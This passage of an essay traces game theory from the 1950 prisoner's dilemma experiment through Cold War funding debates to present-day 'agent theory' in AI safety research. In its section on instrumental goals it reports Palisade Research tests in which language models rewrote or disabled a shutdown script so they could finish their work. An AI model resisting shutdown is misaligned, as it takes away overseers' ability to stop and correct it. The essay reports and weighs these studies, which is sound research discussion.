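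The 60 rounds of mutual cooperation follow from the totals. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. If both cooperated in *m* rounds, Alchian cooperated alone 68 − *m* times and Williams 78 − *m* times. Alchian therefore earned *m*/2 − (68 − *m*) + (78 − *m*) cents, or *m*/2 + 10, which equals 40 only if *m* is 60. The same count gives Williams 65 cents, so the two sources agree.

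The players also kept logs. Alchian began by expecting both of them to defect, while Williams saw early that cooperation would pay. Alchian resented earning less and defected now and then, and Williams punished him on the next move. "The stinker," Williams wrote after one of these defections. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

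Flood thought the theory needed an extra principle to predict what people would agree on. In *Some Experimental Games*, his 1958 report on six experiments, he suggested that bargainers split the difference. If a seller would accept $400 for a used car and the buyer would pay up to $600, they should settle on $500. He found that this rule worked reasonably well in his experiments.

Nash took part in another early test, a small experiment on games with several players. He and the mathematicians Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and Evar Nering presented it at a 1952 conference in Santa Monica sponsored by the Ford Foundation and the University of Michigan, and published it in 1954. Such games are hard to predict because the players can form coalitions, and a rival offer can break up any agreement. For example, suppose any two of three players can take 30 cents by agreeing how to divide it. If two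 of them agree on 15 cents each, the third can offer one of them 20 cents to switch sides, and the player left out can then make a better offer.

Kalisch and his colleagues tried to make this manageable by restricting the bargaining. In some games the players did not know who their opponents were and could only bid, accept, decline or make a counter-offer in a few set ways. The players took home money in proportion to their winnings. The results gave mixed support to the theories tested.

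The experimenters advised against keeping the same people together for many rounds, because the players tended to treat the whole series as one more complicated game. They also recommended games that put players in unequal positions, because players in equal positions often split the money equally. This suggested that some players cared about fairness as well as money, in which case the money didn't fully measure their payoffs.

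The results discouraged Milnor. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash, which says Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social behaviour and thought they were unlikely to become useful in the foreseeable future. He was an excellent mathematician who had seen the evidence first-hand, and he was right that the theory's assumptions about rationality were unrealistic, but he was wrong about its usefulness, at least over a few decades. If someone had asked him in 1954 whether to keep funding game theory, he would probably have said no.

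### Nash's reply

Nash objected that Flood and Dresher had not tested what they thought they had. Their players met 100 times and could reward and punish each other, so the 100 rounds made up one large game.

Nash's point alone did not account for the failed prediction. In round 100 neither player has to fear retaliation, so both should defect. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, neither can reward cooperation in round 99, so both should defect then too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. This is called backward induction, and Nash agreed that it still made constant defection the only exact equilibrium.

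He pointed out that the players would be very close to an equilibrium if each cooperated until the other defected, and then defected for the rest of the game. Alchian could gain at most half a cent by deviating from this, and Williams one cent, both by defecting in the last round. If nobody knew when the game would end, or if it went on forever and later earnings counted for slightly less, the pair of strategies could be an exact equilibrium.

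Nash thought 100 rounds were too many for people to reason through backwards, so he expected them to play roughly as if the game had no fixed end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". This describes rounds 99 and 100 well, but he wrote it after seeing the results. He was also surprised that the players had earned so little, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational."

He did predict that the results would be quite different if the players changed partners each round and did not learn anyone's choices until the end, an experiment nobody had run. Friedman and Oprea ran sessions close to this in *A Continuous Dilemma* (2012). Students played prisoner's dilemmas for 60 seconds at a time, then moved to a new, randomly chosen partner. In some sessions they saw the other player's choice only at the end of the minute, and after twelve periods of practice, mutual cooperation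 was about zero. In other sessions the players could see and answer each other's moves at once, and they cooperated about 80% of the time on average.

Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comments but said they would not change their interpretation. Each side had a good case. Nash was right about which game Alchian and Williams were playing, but his exact equilibrium failed to predict their choices in that game too, and his near-equilibrium was not yet part of any theory.

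Early evidence on repeated games was also inconsistent. Luce and Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, but experiments in the late 1950s found little cooperation. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) attributed much of the disagreement to differences in how economists and psychologists set up their experiments. It would have been hard to say in 1960 which results the theory needed to explain.

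### How theorists used the anomaly

The best-known explanation came 32 years after the experiment, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson (1982). Using Harsanyi's idea that players can be of different types, they showed that a small doubt about the other player's type can make cooperation rational for most of a long game.

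In a simplified version, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The game lasts *N* rounds. Suppose that with probability *p* your partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying your last move, and otherwise always defects.

- If you always defect, you get 5 and then 1 in each later round against tit-for-tat, a total of *N* + 4. Against a constant defector you get *N*.
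- If you try cooperation, you cooperate in the first round and see what happens. Against tit-for-tat you carry on cooperating and defect only in the last round, for a total of 3*N* + 2. Against a constant defector you get 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, a total of *N* − 1.

Trying cooperation therefore loses you 1 point if your partner is a defector and gains you 2*N* − 2 points if your partner plays tit-for-tat. It raises your expected score when *p*(2*N* − 2) is greater than 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/(2*N* − 1). The threshold is 1/199, or about 0.5%, for 100 rounds and about 5% for ten rounds.

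The full model is harder to analyze because the partner also thinks ahead. A partner who would rather defect has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since revealing their type would end a profitable run of cooperation. A reputation for playing tit-for-tat is worth less near the end, so cooperation breaks down. The backward-induction argument fails because it needs both players to be certain that the other will defect in the last round whatever has happened before.

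Roy Radner (1986) took up Nash's other suggestion, that players may not bother with very small gains. Suppose your partner plans to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and you don't know which round. With the payoffs above, if you plan to cooperate until just before the last round and defect sooner only if your partner does, you score at most 3 points less than you would with the best plan, however early your partner defects. If you defect from the start and your partner would have cooperated throughout, you score 198 points less over 100 rounds.

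Friedman and Oprea tested a related prediction, that people will cooperate more when they can respond faster. They divided the same 60 seconds into anywhere from two to 60 rounds. Mutual cooperation was close to zero with two rounds and rose almost in proportion as the rounds got shorter. With 60 rounds, it was near the level seen when players could respond at any moment. Their experiment supports the idea Nash suggested in 1950.

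The reputation model has done less well. In experiments with ten-round games, most people cooperate early, cooperation starts to break down around the fifth round, and few people cooperate after the eighth. This roughly fits the model. But Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1996 that cooperation fell gradually instead of collapsing, and that some people still cooperated in the last round, when a reputation could no longer help them. Friedman and Oprea called the incomplete breakdown an unsolved puzzle.

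These repairs can also explain too much. When a game has no fixed end and the players are patient, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are constant defection and many patterns in between. This result, called the folk theorem, rules out very little, so experimenters have had to find out which equilibria people reach. They have found that people cooperate more when another round is more likely, and less when defection pays more.

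### Equilibrium still predicts people badly

Laboratory evidence has also undermined the account of individual choice that game theory rests on. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a guaranteed 100 million francs (A) and a gamble (B) with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He then asked them to choose between an 11% chance of 100 million (C) and a 10% chance of 500 million (D). Many people chose A and then D.

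No one who maximises expected utility can prefer both A to B and D to C. A and B share an 89% chance of 100 million. Without that shared chance, A is an 11% chance of 100 million and B is a 10% chance of 500 million. These are C and D, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Allais's choices were hypothetical, but later experimenters found the same pattern with small amounts of real money.

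Reinhard Selten, who had twice refined Nash equilibrium, later helped show how badly it predicts behaviour. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) describes his 2008 study with Thorsten Chmura, in which four models that allow for human limitations all predicted play better than equilibrium did. In the 2019 tests, neural networks did even better on games outside their training data.

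The largest comparison is by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They recruited 4,900 people online and collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games. Each player met a new partner in each game and got no feedback, so the data show how people play a game for the first time. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices, then scored other models from 0% (guessing at random) to 100% (matching the network).

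| Model | Assumptions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each player responds perfectly to what the other will do | 24% |
| Behavioural model | Players think one step ahead, make errors and dislike risk | 82% |
| Behavioural model that neural networks adjust to each game | The amount of error and the depth of reasoning depend on the game | 97% |

In the behavioural model of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who thinks one step ahead assumes that the partner will choose at random. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 on average and defecting 3. The player chooses the better option more often the bigger this difference is, but not always. The probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + exp(1.5η)), where η measures how reliably the player picks the better option. If η is 1, and leaving aside risk, the player cooperates about 18% of the time, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts that nobody cooperates.

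Zhu and colleagues found that people made more errors in games that were harder to think about. In a second experiment with 500 new games, players took longer on the harder games and were less sure that they had chosen well.

These results count against Nash equilibrium more than against game theory as a whole, because the behavioural models still use expected utility, beliefs about the other player and responses to those beliefs. *ElementaryNet* (2025) tests this more directly with a neural network that provably cannot reason about what another player will do. By itself, this network predicted people's choices far worse than GameNet, the best existing model. When the researchers added simulated players who respond to the network's predictions, the two models did equally well. Predicting human play well apparently requires some strategic reasoning, but much less than equilibrium assumes.

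Outside the laboratory, the most serious failure concerned nuclear war. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) recounts that von Neumann saw the conflict with the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In that game, attacking first was the better choice whatever the other side did, so he argued that the United States should attack at once. Neither side attacked in four decades. Field concludes that a theory of rational, self-interested players gives little guidance on deterrence.

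A defender of game theory can reply that von Neumann got the payoffs wrong. A country that expects retaliation to destroy it does not gain from attacking, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Field thinks von Neumann's description holds as long as an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's ability or will to retaliate. That seems too strong, since a small chance of success may not make an attack worth the risk. But if theorists can defend the theory by changing the payoffs after seeing what happened, they can make it fit any outcome, so it no longer predicts anything.

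### What worked instead

The prisoner's dilemma, one of the most useful ideas in social science, came out of the failed test of 1950. Flood and Dresher designed the game only as a hard test of equilibrium. Researchers in several fields then used it to think about arms races, public goods and other situations in which individually sensible choices add up to a bad result. Flood and Dresher hoped someone would resolve the dilemma with a better theory, but no one did. The game was useful because it described the problem clearly, and people could use it without believing that everyone defects.

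Game theory has been most successful as a tool for designing rules. One of the main examples is Alvin Roth's work on matching doctors to hospitals. In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Roth compared designing markets to building bridges. In the simplest theory of a bridge, the beams are perfectly rigid and gravity is the only force. Engineers need that theory, but they also have to know about soil, wind and metal fatigue, which they study with experiments and computer models. Roth argued that economists who design markets also need experiments and computer models to supplement game theory.

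British hospitals provided an unusually good test of the theory's advice because, from the 1960s, different regions introduced different schemes for placing new doctors. Some schemes produced stable matches, as Gale and Shapley's procedure does. In a stable match, no doctor and hospital would both prefer to pair up with each other instead. Newcastle instead multiplied each doctor's ranking of a hospital by that hospital's ranking of the doctor and made the matches with the lowest products first.

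This scheme can produce matches that people want to escape. Suppose a doctor's first-choice hospital ranks her fifth, for a product of 5. Her second choice ranks her second, for a product of 4, so the scheme sends her there. Her first choice may then have to take a doctor it ranks sixth. She and that hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, so they have a reason to arrange it privately before the scheme runs. Doctors and hospitals began making such arrangements, and Newcastle eventually abandoned the scheme. Roth found that the stable schemes lasted and most of the unstable ones failed, although two small ones survived.

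The regions differed in many ways besides their schemes, so John Kagel and Roth compared the two schemes in the laboratory. Participants could match early at a cost or wait for the central scheme. Early matching became much less common under the stable scheme but not under Newcastle's. Experiments also helped with the spectrum auctions. Charles Plott ran trial auctions at the California Institute of Technology while the FCC was settling its rules.

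Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, saw the need for experimental work in 1960. He argued that no one could work out the principles of successful play by pure reasoning, and that game theory was "badly underdeveloped from the experimental side". Roth thinks that designing an experiment helps even before anyone runs it, because it makes people notice features of a theory that they had ignored, as happened with the prisoner's dilemma.

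### When a repair counts as progress

The philosopher Imre Lakatos observed that scientists rarely abandon a theory after one wrong prediction, and he thought they were often right not to. They keep its central ideas and change the assumptions around them. Lakatos proposed judging the theory by whether those changes lead to new predictions that come true.

When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers suggested another unknown planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without it. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its repairs keep leading to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away its failures.

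Game theory does fairly well on this test when people meet repeatedly. Nash correctly predicted that changing partners would alter the results. Later theory suggested that people would cooperate more if they could respond faster, and Friedman and Oprea confirmed this. The evidence for the reputation model is weaker. It correctly implies that people will cooperate less when the reward for defecting rises, but so do several simpler models. Equilibrium does badly as a general theory of how people play a game for the first time, and the models that replaced it came mostly from psychology and data.

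Market design did better. Roth's claim that unstable matching schemes tend to collapse was a risky prediction about institutions that Gale and Shapley had not studied, and evidence from hospitals and laboratory experiments supported it.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, objected that Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover but set no limit on how long that might take, so a supporter can always ask for more time. A funder can use Lakatos's test to judge how a programme has done so far, and game theory would probably have scored poorly in 1960. But the test gives a funder no way to decide when to stop paying for a programme.

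### Testing agent theory's claims

Agent theory is hard to judge by failed predictions because much of it isn't meant to predict anything. In an essay on Nash's work, Milnor distinguished normative theories of how people should choose from descriptive theories of how they do. He thought expected utility was quite reasonable as a normative theory but might be unrealistic as a description. Logical induction is normative in a similar sense, so no experiment could refute it.

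But the case for agent theory as a way to make AI safe also depends on descriptive claims. If powerful AI systems are nothing like the theory's ideal agents, knowing how an ideal agent reasons may not help anyone control those systems.

#### Coherent preferences

Many agent theorists expect capable agents to act as if they were maximising expected utility. The usual argument is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap to an option it prefers, and after three swaps it has what it started with and three pennies less.

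Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this consistency in language models by asking each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and measuring how well a single scale of values could account for its answers. Larger models' answers fitted such a scale better, as agent theorists would expect. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' stated preferences could change with a question's layout. Kalisch and his colleagues had a similar problem in 1952, when seemingly minor features of the set-up affected how people played.

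Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in 2018. If a utility function can refer to everything an agent ever does, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that keeps paying for swaps would be rational if it valued swapping. The coherence claim can therefore be false only if someone first specifies what the agent's preferences are about. Mazeika and colleagues did so, which makes their test useful even if the result turns out to be fragile.

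#### Instrumental goals

Another claim is that agents with almost any goal will seek certain things that help them reach it, such as staying switched on. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down partway through. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish. They did this much less often when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

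Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. A model told both to finish ten problems and to accept a shutdown has to guess which comes first. In their tests, the resistance disappeared when they made clear that the shutdown had priority. Palisade later found that several newer models, including GPT-5, still sometimes interfered with shutdown when told not to.

Agent theorists predict that models will resist because they are trying to finish their task, so that motive is a weak reason to dismiss these results, as some people have. The ambiguity of the instructions matters more. If a clear instruction reliably stops the behaviour, the systems are easier to correct than the theory suggests. If it doesn't, the theory's prediction has held in a simple case.

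#### Play in games

Language models have also played the games that Flood and Dresher tested on people. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but never cooperated again after the other player defected once, much like a player following the strategy that Nash described in 1950. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player might make mistakes.

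GPT-4 did worse in games where two players want to meet but prefer different places. People often take turns in such games. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate but did not adjust its own moves. It did better when the researchers asked it to state its prediction before choosing. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that people's ability to choose the best response varied more from game to game than their ability to guess what others would do.

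These studies used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may play differently. Altair's objection to experiments on today's models would also apply here. He may be right, just as Nash was right that 100 linked rounds were a different game. But Nash also said which experiment would give a different result. Without a similar statement about which systems would count, nobody can tell whether evidence from AI supports the theory.

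#### World models

Some recent theorems apply to any sufficiently capable agent, however it is built. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts what its actions will do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that because the world is its own best model, intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

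Their proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time, and the researchers want to know whether the robot has learned this. They give it a goal that it can meet either by opening the door at most *k* times in 100 pushes or by opening it more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of these options. A capable robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is well below 70 and "at most *k*" when *k* is well above 70. The value of *k* at which it switches reveals the probability.

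The theorem allows for imperfect agents. Let *P* be the true probability of a result, *n* the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with a perfect agent. The error in the extracted probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, *P* is 0.7. If the agent does only half as well as a perfect one, the error is at most about 9 percentage points on goals of up to 101 steps, and less than one point on goals of up to 10,001 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model of its environment, even if it often fails.

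The bound is much less informative about rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 attempts, the same agent with 101-step goals could be wrong about its probability by 0.6 percentage points, six times the true value, so the agent might know nothing about a rare accident. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need not reveal any model.

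This proof requires only that the agent succeeds often enough. Unlike the argument for coherent preferences, it doesn't assume that the agent is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which Richens and colleagues say current agents are not. They also tested the method on trained agents. The extracted model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theory implies, and it remained accurate even for agents that fell well short of the theorem's requirements. By Lakatos's standard this is a small success, although it came from a company's researchers, not the group around MIRI.

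The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent has a separate model inside it that it consults when making plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that researchers use "world model" for several different things, including video generators and learned simulators. And the theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, whose rules never change, and in which it can always get from any state to any other, so nobody could use it to predict what an agent will do in a situation where one mistake is permanent.

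*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes some of these limits. It extends the result to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random, and it shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. This is the kind of repair Lakatos had in mind, because it applies the original claim to new cases where it could have failed. But the agent in both papers is still like Alexei with his video game, and neither result covers an agent like Emmy.

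## Does a theory come to serve its sponsor's view of the problem?

A theory can come to serve its sponsor's view, though rarely because the sponsor dictates the results. Military planners took up the parts of game theory that turned war into a calculation and made little use of the rest. But the military paid for Nash's equilibrium, which suited its planners badly, and for Arrow's theorem, which cast doubt on treating a country as a single player. Agent theory depends on a few donors who share many beliefs, and critics dispute its usual picture of an AI as a single maximiser of expected utility. But its researchers held that picture before most of the money arrived, and some have since given up parts of it.

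### Military money and physics

Historians first debated this question about physics. According to Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020), the military supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The figures come from the historian Paul Forman, who argued in 1987 that money on this scale changed what physicists studied. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* quotes his conclusion that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy".

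Stuart Leslie argued more broadly, in a 1993 book about MIT and Stanford, that in many disciplines "the military set the paradigm for postwar American science" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War*, 2017). At those universities, the armed forces paid for new laboratories for air defence and electronic warfare.

Kevles reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cold war and hot physics*. He found that physics flourished and became more varied under the defence agencies, which paid for particle physics as well as microelectronics. In their reviews of Leslie's book, Kevles and Roger Geiger accepted that MIT and Stanford had grown on military money, but thought Leslie had not shown that the money drew researchers away from the path they would otherwise have taken. They thought it had added to work already under way.

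The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how science would otherwise have developed. The history of Stanford's two-mile particle accelerator seems to support Kevles. In 1957 Stanford's physicists asked three government agencies for $78 million to build it, and Wang notes that they justified the cost almost entirely by its value to physics. Officials supplied the political reasons. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission defended all such spending as part of the Cold War, and President Eisenhower backed the accelerator as a show of scientific strength after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

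Other cases support Forman. Physics Today's *cold war science* describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics, the study of how materials respond to very intense light, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s that lasers could shoot down missiles. But the Office of Naval Research spent half its research money on nonmilitary work, so one patron could steer one field without steering another.

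The economic study *Retreating from Science* examines the fall in the Defense Department's support for university research, which had dropped by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. The numbers of university scientists and new PhDs fell as well, as did the amount of research. These declines are good evidence that military money had made American science larger, but they can't show whether it had also changed the direction of research.

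The two sides are partly talking about different things. A patron can affect which questions researchers ask, which assumptions they leave unexamined, and who judges their work. Stanford's physicists chose their own question, but the small group that judged their proposal overlapped with the group that made it. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the accelerator project's leaders, became a consultant to the president's science advisers in 1958, while they were still advising on the project.

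### The dispute over game theory

Two historians have made Forman's kind of argument about game theory. Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* (2002) argues that economists took their modern picture of a rational person, as a kind of information processor, largely from military-funded research. Sonja Amadae's *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003) treats rational choice theory as a Cold War creation that helped defend capitalist democracy against communism. The economists Coyne and Bills also list the distortion of academic disciplines among RAND's harms.

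Erickson instead describes game theory as a cluster of metaphors, notations and techniques that accidents of history have held together. If he is right, the military could not have given game theory one lasting character, because the theory never had one. Planners used it to calculate, psychologists used it to design experiments, and biologists dropped the assumption that players are rational.

These accounts are more alike than they seem. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, which hosted part of Erickson's research, says military funding was significant in the theory's early development. It adds that game theory helped to unite several sciences, but only by adopting a narrow idea of rationality. People in different fields who share a loose set of tools can also pick up the same assumption. According to Weintraub, Erickson and his co-authors found one such assumption among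 Cold War theorists, who usually assumed that a set of definite rules could capture whatever rationality was.

### Zero-sum games as optimisation

Military planners did change the purpose of the theory of zero-sum games. Weintraub writes that it became a theory of optimisation, which means finding the largest or smallest value of some quantity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered game theory as an alternative to the simple optimisation they saw in mathematical economics.

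The mathematics made the change easy. In the river crossing, the fugitive takes the safe bridge with probability *p* and wants to guarantee himself the largest possible chance of escape, *v*. He needs *p* ≥ *v*, in case the pursuer waits at the rocky bridge, and (1 − *p*)/2 ≥ *v*, in case she waits at the safe one. The largest *v* that meets both conditions is 1/3, when *p* is also 1/3. No unknown is squared or multiplied by another, so this is a linear programme.

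The pursuer has a corresponding problem. If she waits at the safe bridge with probability *q*, she wants the smallest *w* for which 1 − *q* ≤ *w* and *q*/2 ≤ *w*, which is also 1/3. Linear programmes come in pairs like this, and when both have solutions, their best values are equal. For zero-sum games, this equality is von Neumann's minimax theorem.

In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician advising the Air Force, devised an efficient method for solving linear programmes. Air Force planners were soon applying such methods to supplies for the Berlin Airlift. They could now treat a thinking enemy much like a shortage of aircraft, as another limit on what they could achieve. Coalitions and bargaining, which took up most of the 1944 book, didn't fit this approach, and interest in linear programming soon overshadowed interest in game theory.

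Optimisation also left open what to optimise. Hounshell writes that RAND's researchers repeatedly ran into this difficulty, which they named the specification problem. Hitch's economists eventually avoided it by choosing smaller problems with clearer goals.

Nash's work is the main evidence against the idea that patrons get the theory they want. The military paid for some of it, but planners had little use for its treatment of bargaining. Nash's work also shows that a theory's assumptions can come from the theorist. The game theorist Martin Shubik told Erickson that choosing a definition of a solution is almost a way of projecting oneself onto society.

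### Helmer's question

The Air Force's problem led Arrow to a question that a university economist might not have asked in that form. In the summer of 1948 he was thinking about how to apply game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. When Helmer raised his question about a country's utility function, Arrow replied that it was no problem because the economist Abram Bergson had already dealt with it. But when Arrow tried to write the explanation, he found it was not so simple.

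A country can easily have inconsistent preferences even if all its citizens have consistent ones. Suppose a government is choosing whether to disarm, contain its rival or attack, and its members divide into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disarm | Contain | Attack |
| B | Contain | Attack | Disarm |
| C | Attack | Disarm | Contain |

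Groups A and C prefer disarming to containing, groups A and B prefer containing to attacking, and groups B and C prefer attacking to disarming. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, but together they form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

Arrow showed that a better voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If the rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options only by how individuals rank that pair, then the same person's preferences must always prevail. A country can therefore act like a single player in this sense only if it is a dictatorship or its voting rule violates one of the other conditions.

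Arrow's result weakened an assumption the planners needed. But Amadae would not call it neutral, because she sees it as part of the Cold War case against the idea that a party or state can speak for a collective will. Patronage may have influenced which problem Arrow chose and how much interest his answer drew, but his proof is valid whoever funded it. The strategists whose work had raised the question went on describing the superpowers as two players, so his answer had little effect on them.

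### Two Cold War Games

RAND's staff disagreed about war games as well. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a study of RAND's archives, describes two rival games from the mid-1950s, one by the mathematicians and one by the social scientists, both called the Cold War Game.

Players in the mathematicians' game managed 19 countries with simple economies based on five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, organise sabotage and go to war. The rules set losses from nuclear attacks as fixed percentages, so a country hit by one kind of hydrogen-bomb attack lost half its capital and 30% of its population. In one early game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, occupied them both. The final round ended in atomic war.

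Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model but not to use their own judgement while it ran. He described the player as something like an analogue computer that receives information and produces decisions. The only political scientist who took part complained that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer replied that it was full of threats, bribes and intrigue, and that he had not aimed for detailed realism.

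The social scientists, led by Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer, thought that culture, psychology and emotion mattered most and that no formula could represent them. In their version of the game, area specialists played governments as they thought those governments would behave, and referees decided whether moves were plausible. A separate team played "Nature" and introduced famines, riots and the deaths of leaders. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956, and three senior diplomats took part in the last. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and players spoke of a crushing sense of responsibility.

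*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* credits this restraint to the game's realism, which made the players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible but hard to prove from two games that differed in their rules, players and length. People who represent a real government in front of colleagues and diplomats may also be careful to protect their reputations. Later games at MIT, which followed the social scientists' model, give the finding some support. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 of them, played between 1958 and 1972, and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two.

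The Air Force was therefore funding two opposing views of war at RAND, and it suppressed neither. But the social scientists remained marginal there, while quantitative methods became the dominant way of thinking about deterrence. The social scientists' game was influential mainly at universities and the State Department.

### The few funders of agent theory

Agent theory has a narrower funding base than game theory had. Much of its money has come from Moskovitz, through Coefficient Giving, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which depends largely on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and both treat catastrophe caused by advanced AI as a serious possibility.

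These beliefs affect which questions seem important. For years, much of the field studied a single extremely capable AI whose makers get one chance to build it correctly. Researchers paid less attention to large numbers of weaker systems, which some newer funding calls cover. In its early years, RAND was similarly preoccupied with a single nuclear exchange. Hounshell writes that the Korean War and the founding of NATO drew RAND away from this focus and into work on logistics and smaller wars.

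It can still be reasonable to focus on one decisive event. If the event would be disastrous and other funders ignore it, a few donors who concentrate on it may be filling a gap. But those donors could all be wrong in the same way, and a researcher who thinks they are has few other places to ask for money.

### The single maximiser

Critics have most often questioned the assumption that a powerful AI will act as one agent with one utility function. Gardner and Baulin (2025) write in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* that many definitions of an agent assume it maximises utility or some measure of performance. They argue that researchers often borrowed this idea from models of human choice without properly checking that it suits machines. They also point out that broad formal definitions can end up including thermostats and even soap bubbles.

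Agent theorists defend the assumption with coherence theorems, which connect consistent choice with maximising expected utility. They usually add that an agent with circular preferences can lose money with every trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem proves the conclusion they need. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not show that breaking any of their consistency conditions leaves an agent worse off.

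One of the conditions is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an AI prefers $11 to $10 but has no preference between a book and either sum. It can't be exactly indifferent in both cases, because the book would then be worth both $10 and $11 to it. A trader might persuade it to swap $11 for the book and then the book for $10, leaving it a dollar poorer.

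Thornley pointed out that the AI can avoid this sure loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Having given up $11, it refuses the $10 and keeps the book. This works even though no utility function represents the AI's preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on agent theory, replied that such an agent would have a reason to change. They compared it to a committee in which each member has a veto. Suppose the committee has two members and is equally likely to receive either of two offers. One gives the first member 3 and takes 1 from the second, and the other swaps these payoffs. Each member vetoes the offer that would leave them worse off, so both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The committee will then behave more like one agent that maximises the members' total payoff.

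This is a strong argument if the members can foresee the offers and bind themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a similar assumption about binding agreements, and Nash made progress by dropping it. It's also unclear whether an AI system with incomplete preferences would contain anything like committee members who could make a deal. Coherence theorems precisely describe a possible kind of agent, but they don't show that training will produce one.

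The dispute matters for corrigibility. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong looked for a utility function that would make an AI accept being switched off without trying to cause or prevent it. None of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements. Thornley suggested an AI that has no preference between being switched off early and late but still prefers to do its task well in whatever time it has. Such an AI would have no reason to give anything up to keep itself running.

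He and his colleagues trained small simulated agents along these lines in 2024. The method may not work for powerful systems, but a researcher who assumes that every agent has complete preferences has no reason to try it.

### Pictures drawn from language models

Language models have also given people other ways to think about advanced AI. In 2022 a researcher who writes as janus proposed that a model trained to predict text is more like a simulator than an agent. It can continue a speech by a saint or a murderer without sharing either character's goals. Eric Drexler had argued in 2019, before chatbots became popular, that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services instead of one agent with a plan of its own.

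Gardner and Baulin go further. They use "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, arguably only living things at present, and "agentic" for AI systems that merely give an impression of purpose. They argue that a language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to describing how it does so. They suggest studying world models and the dynamics of whole systems instead.

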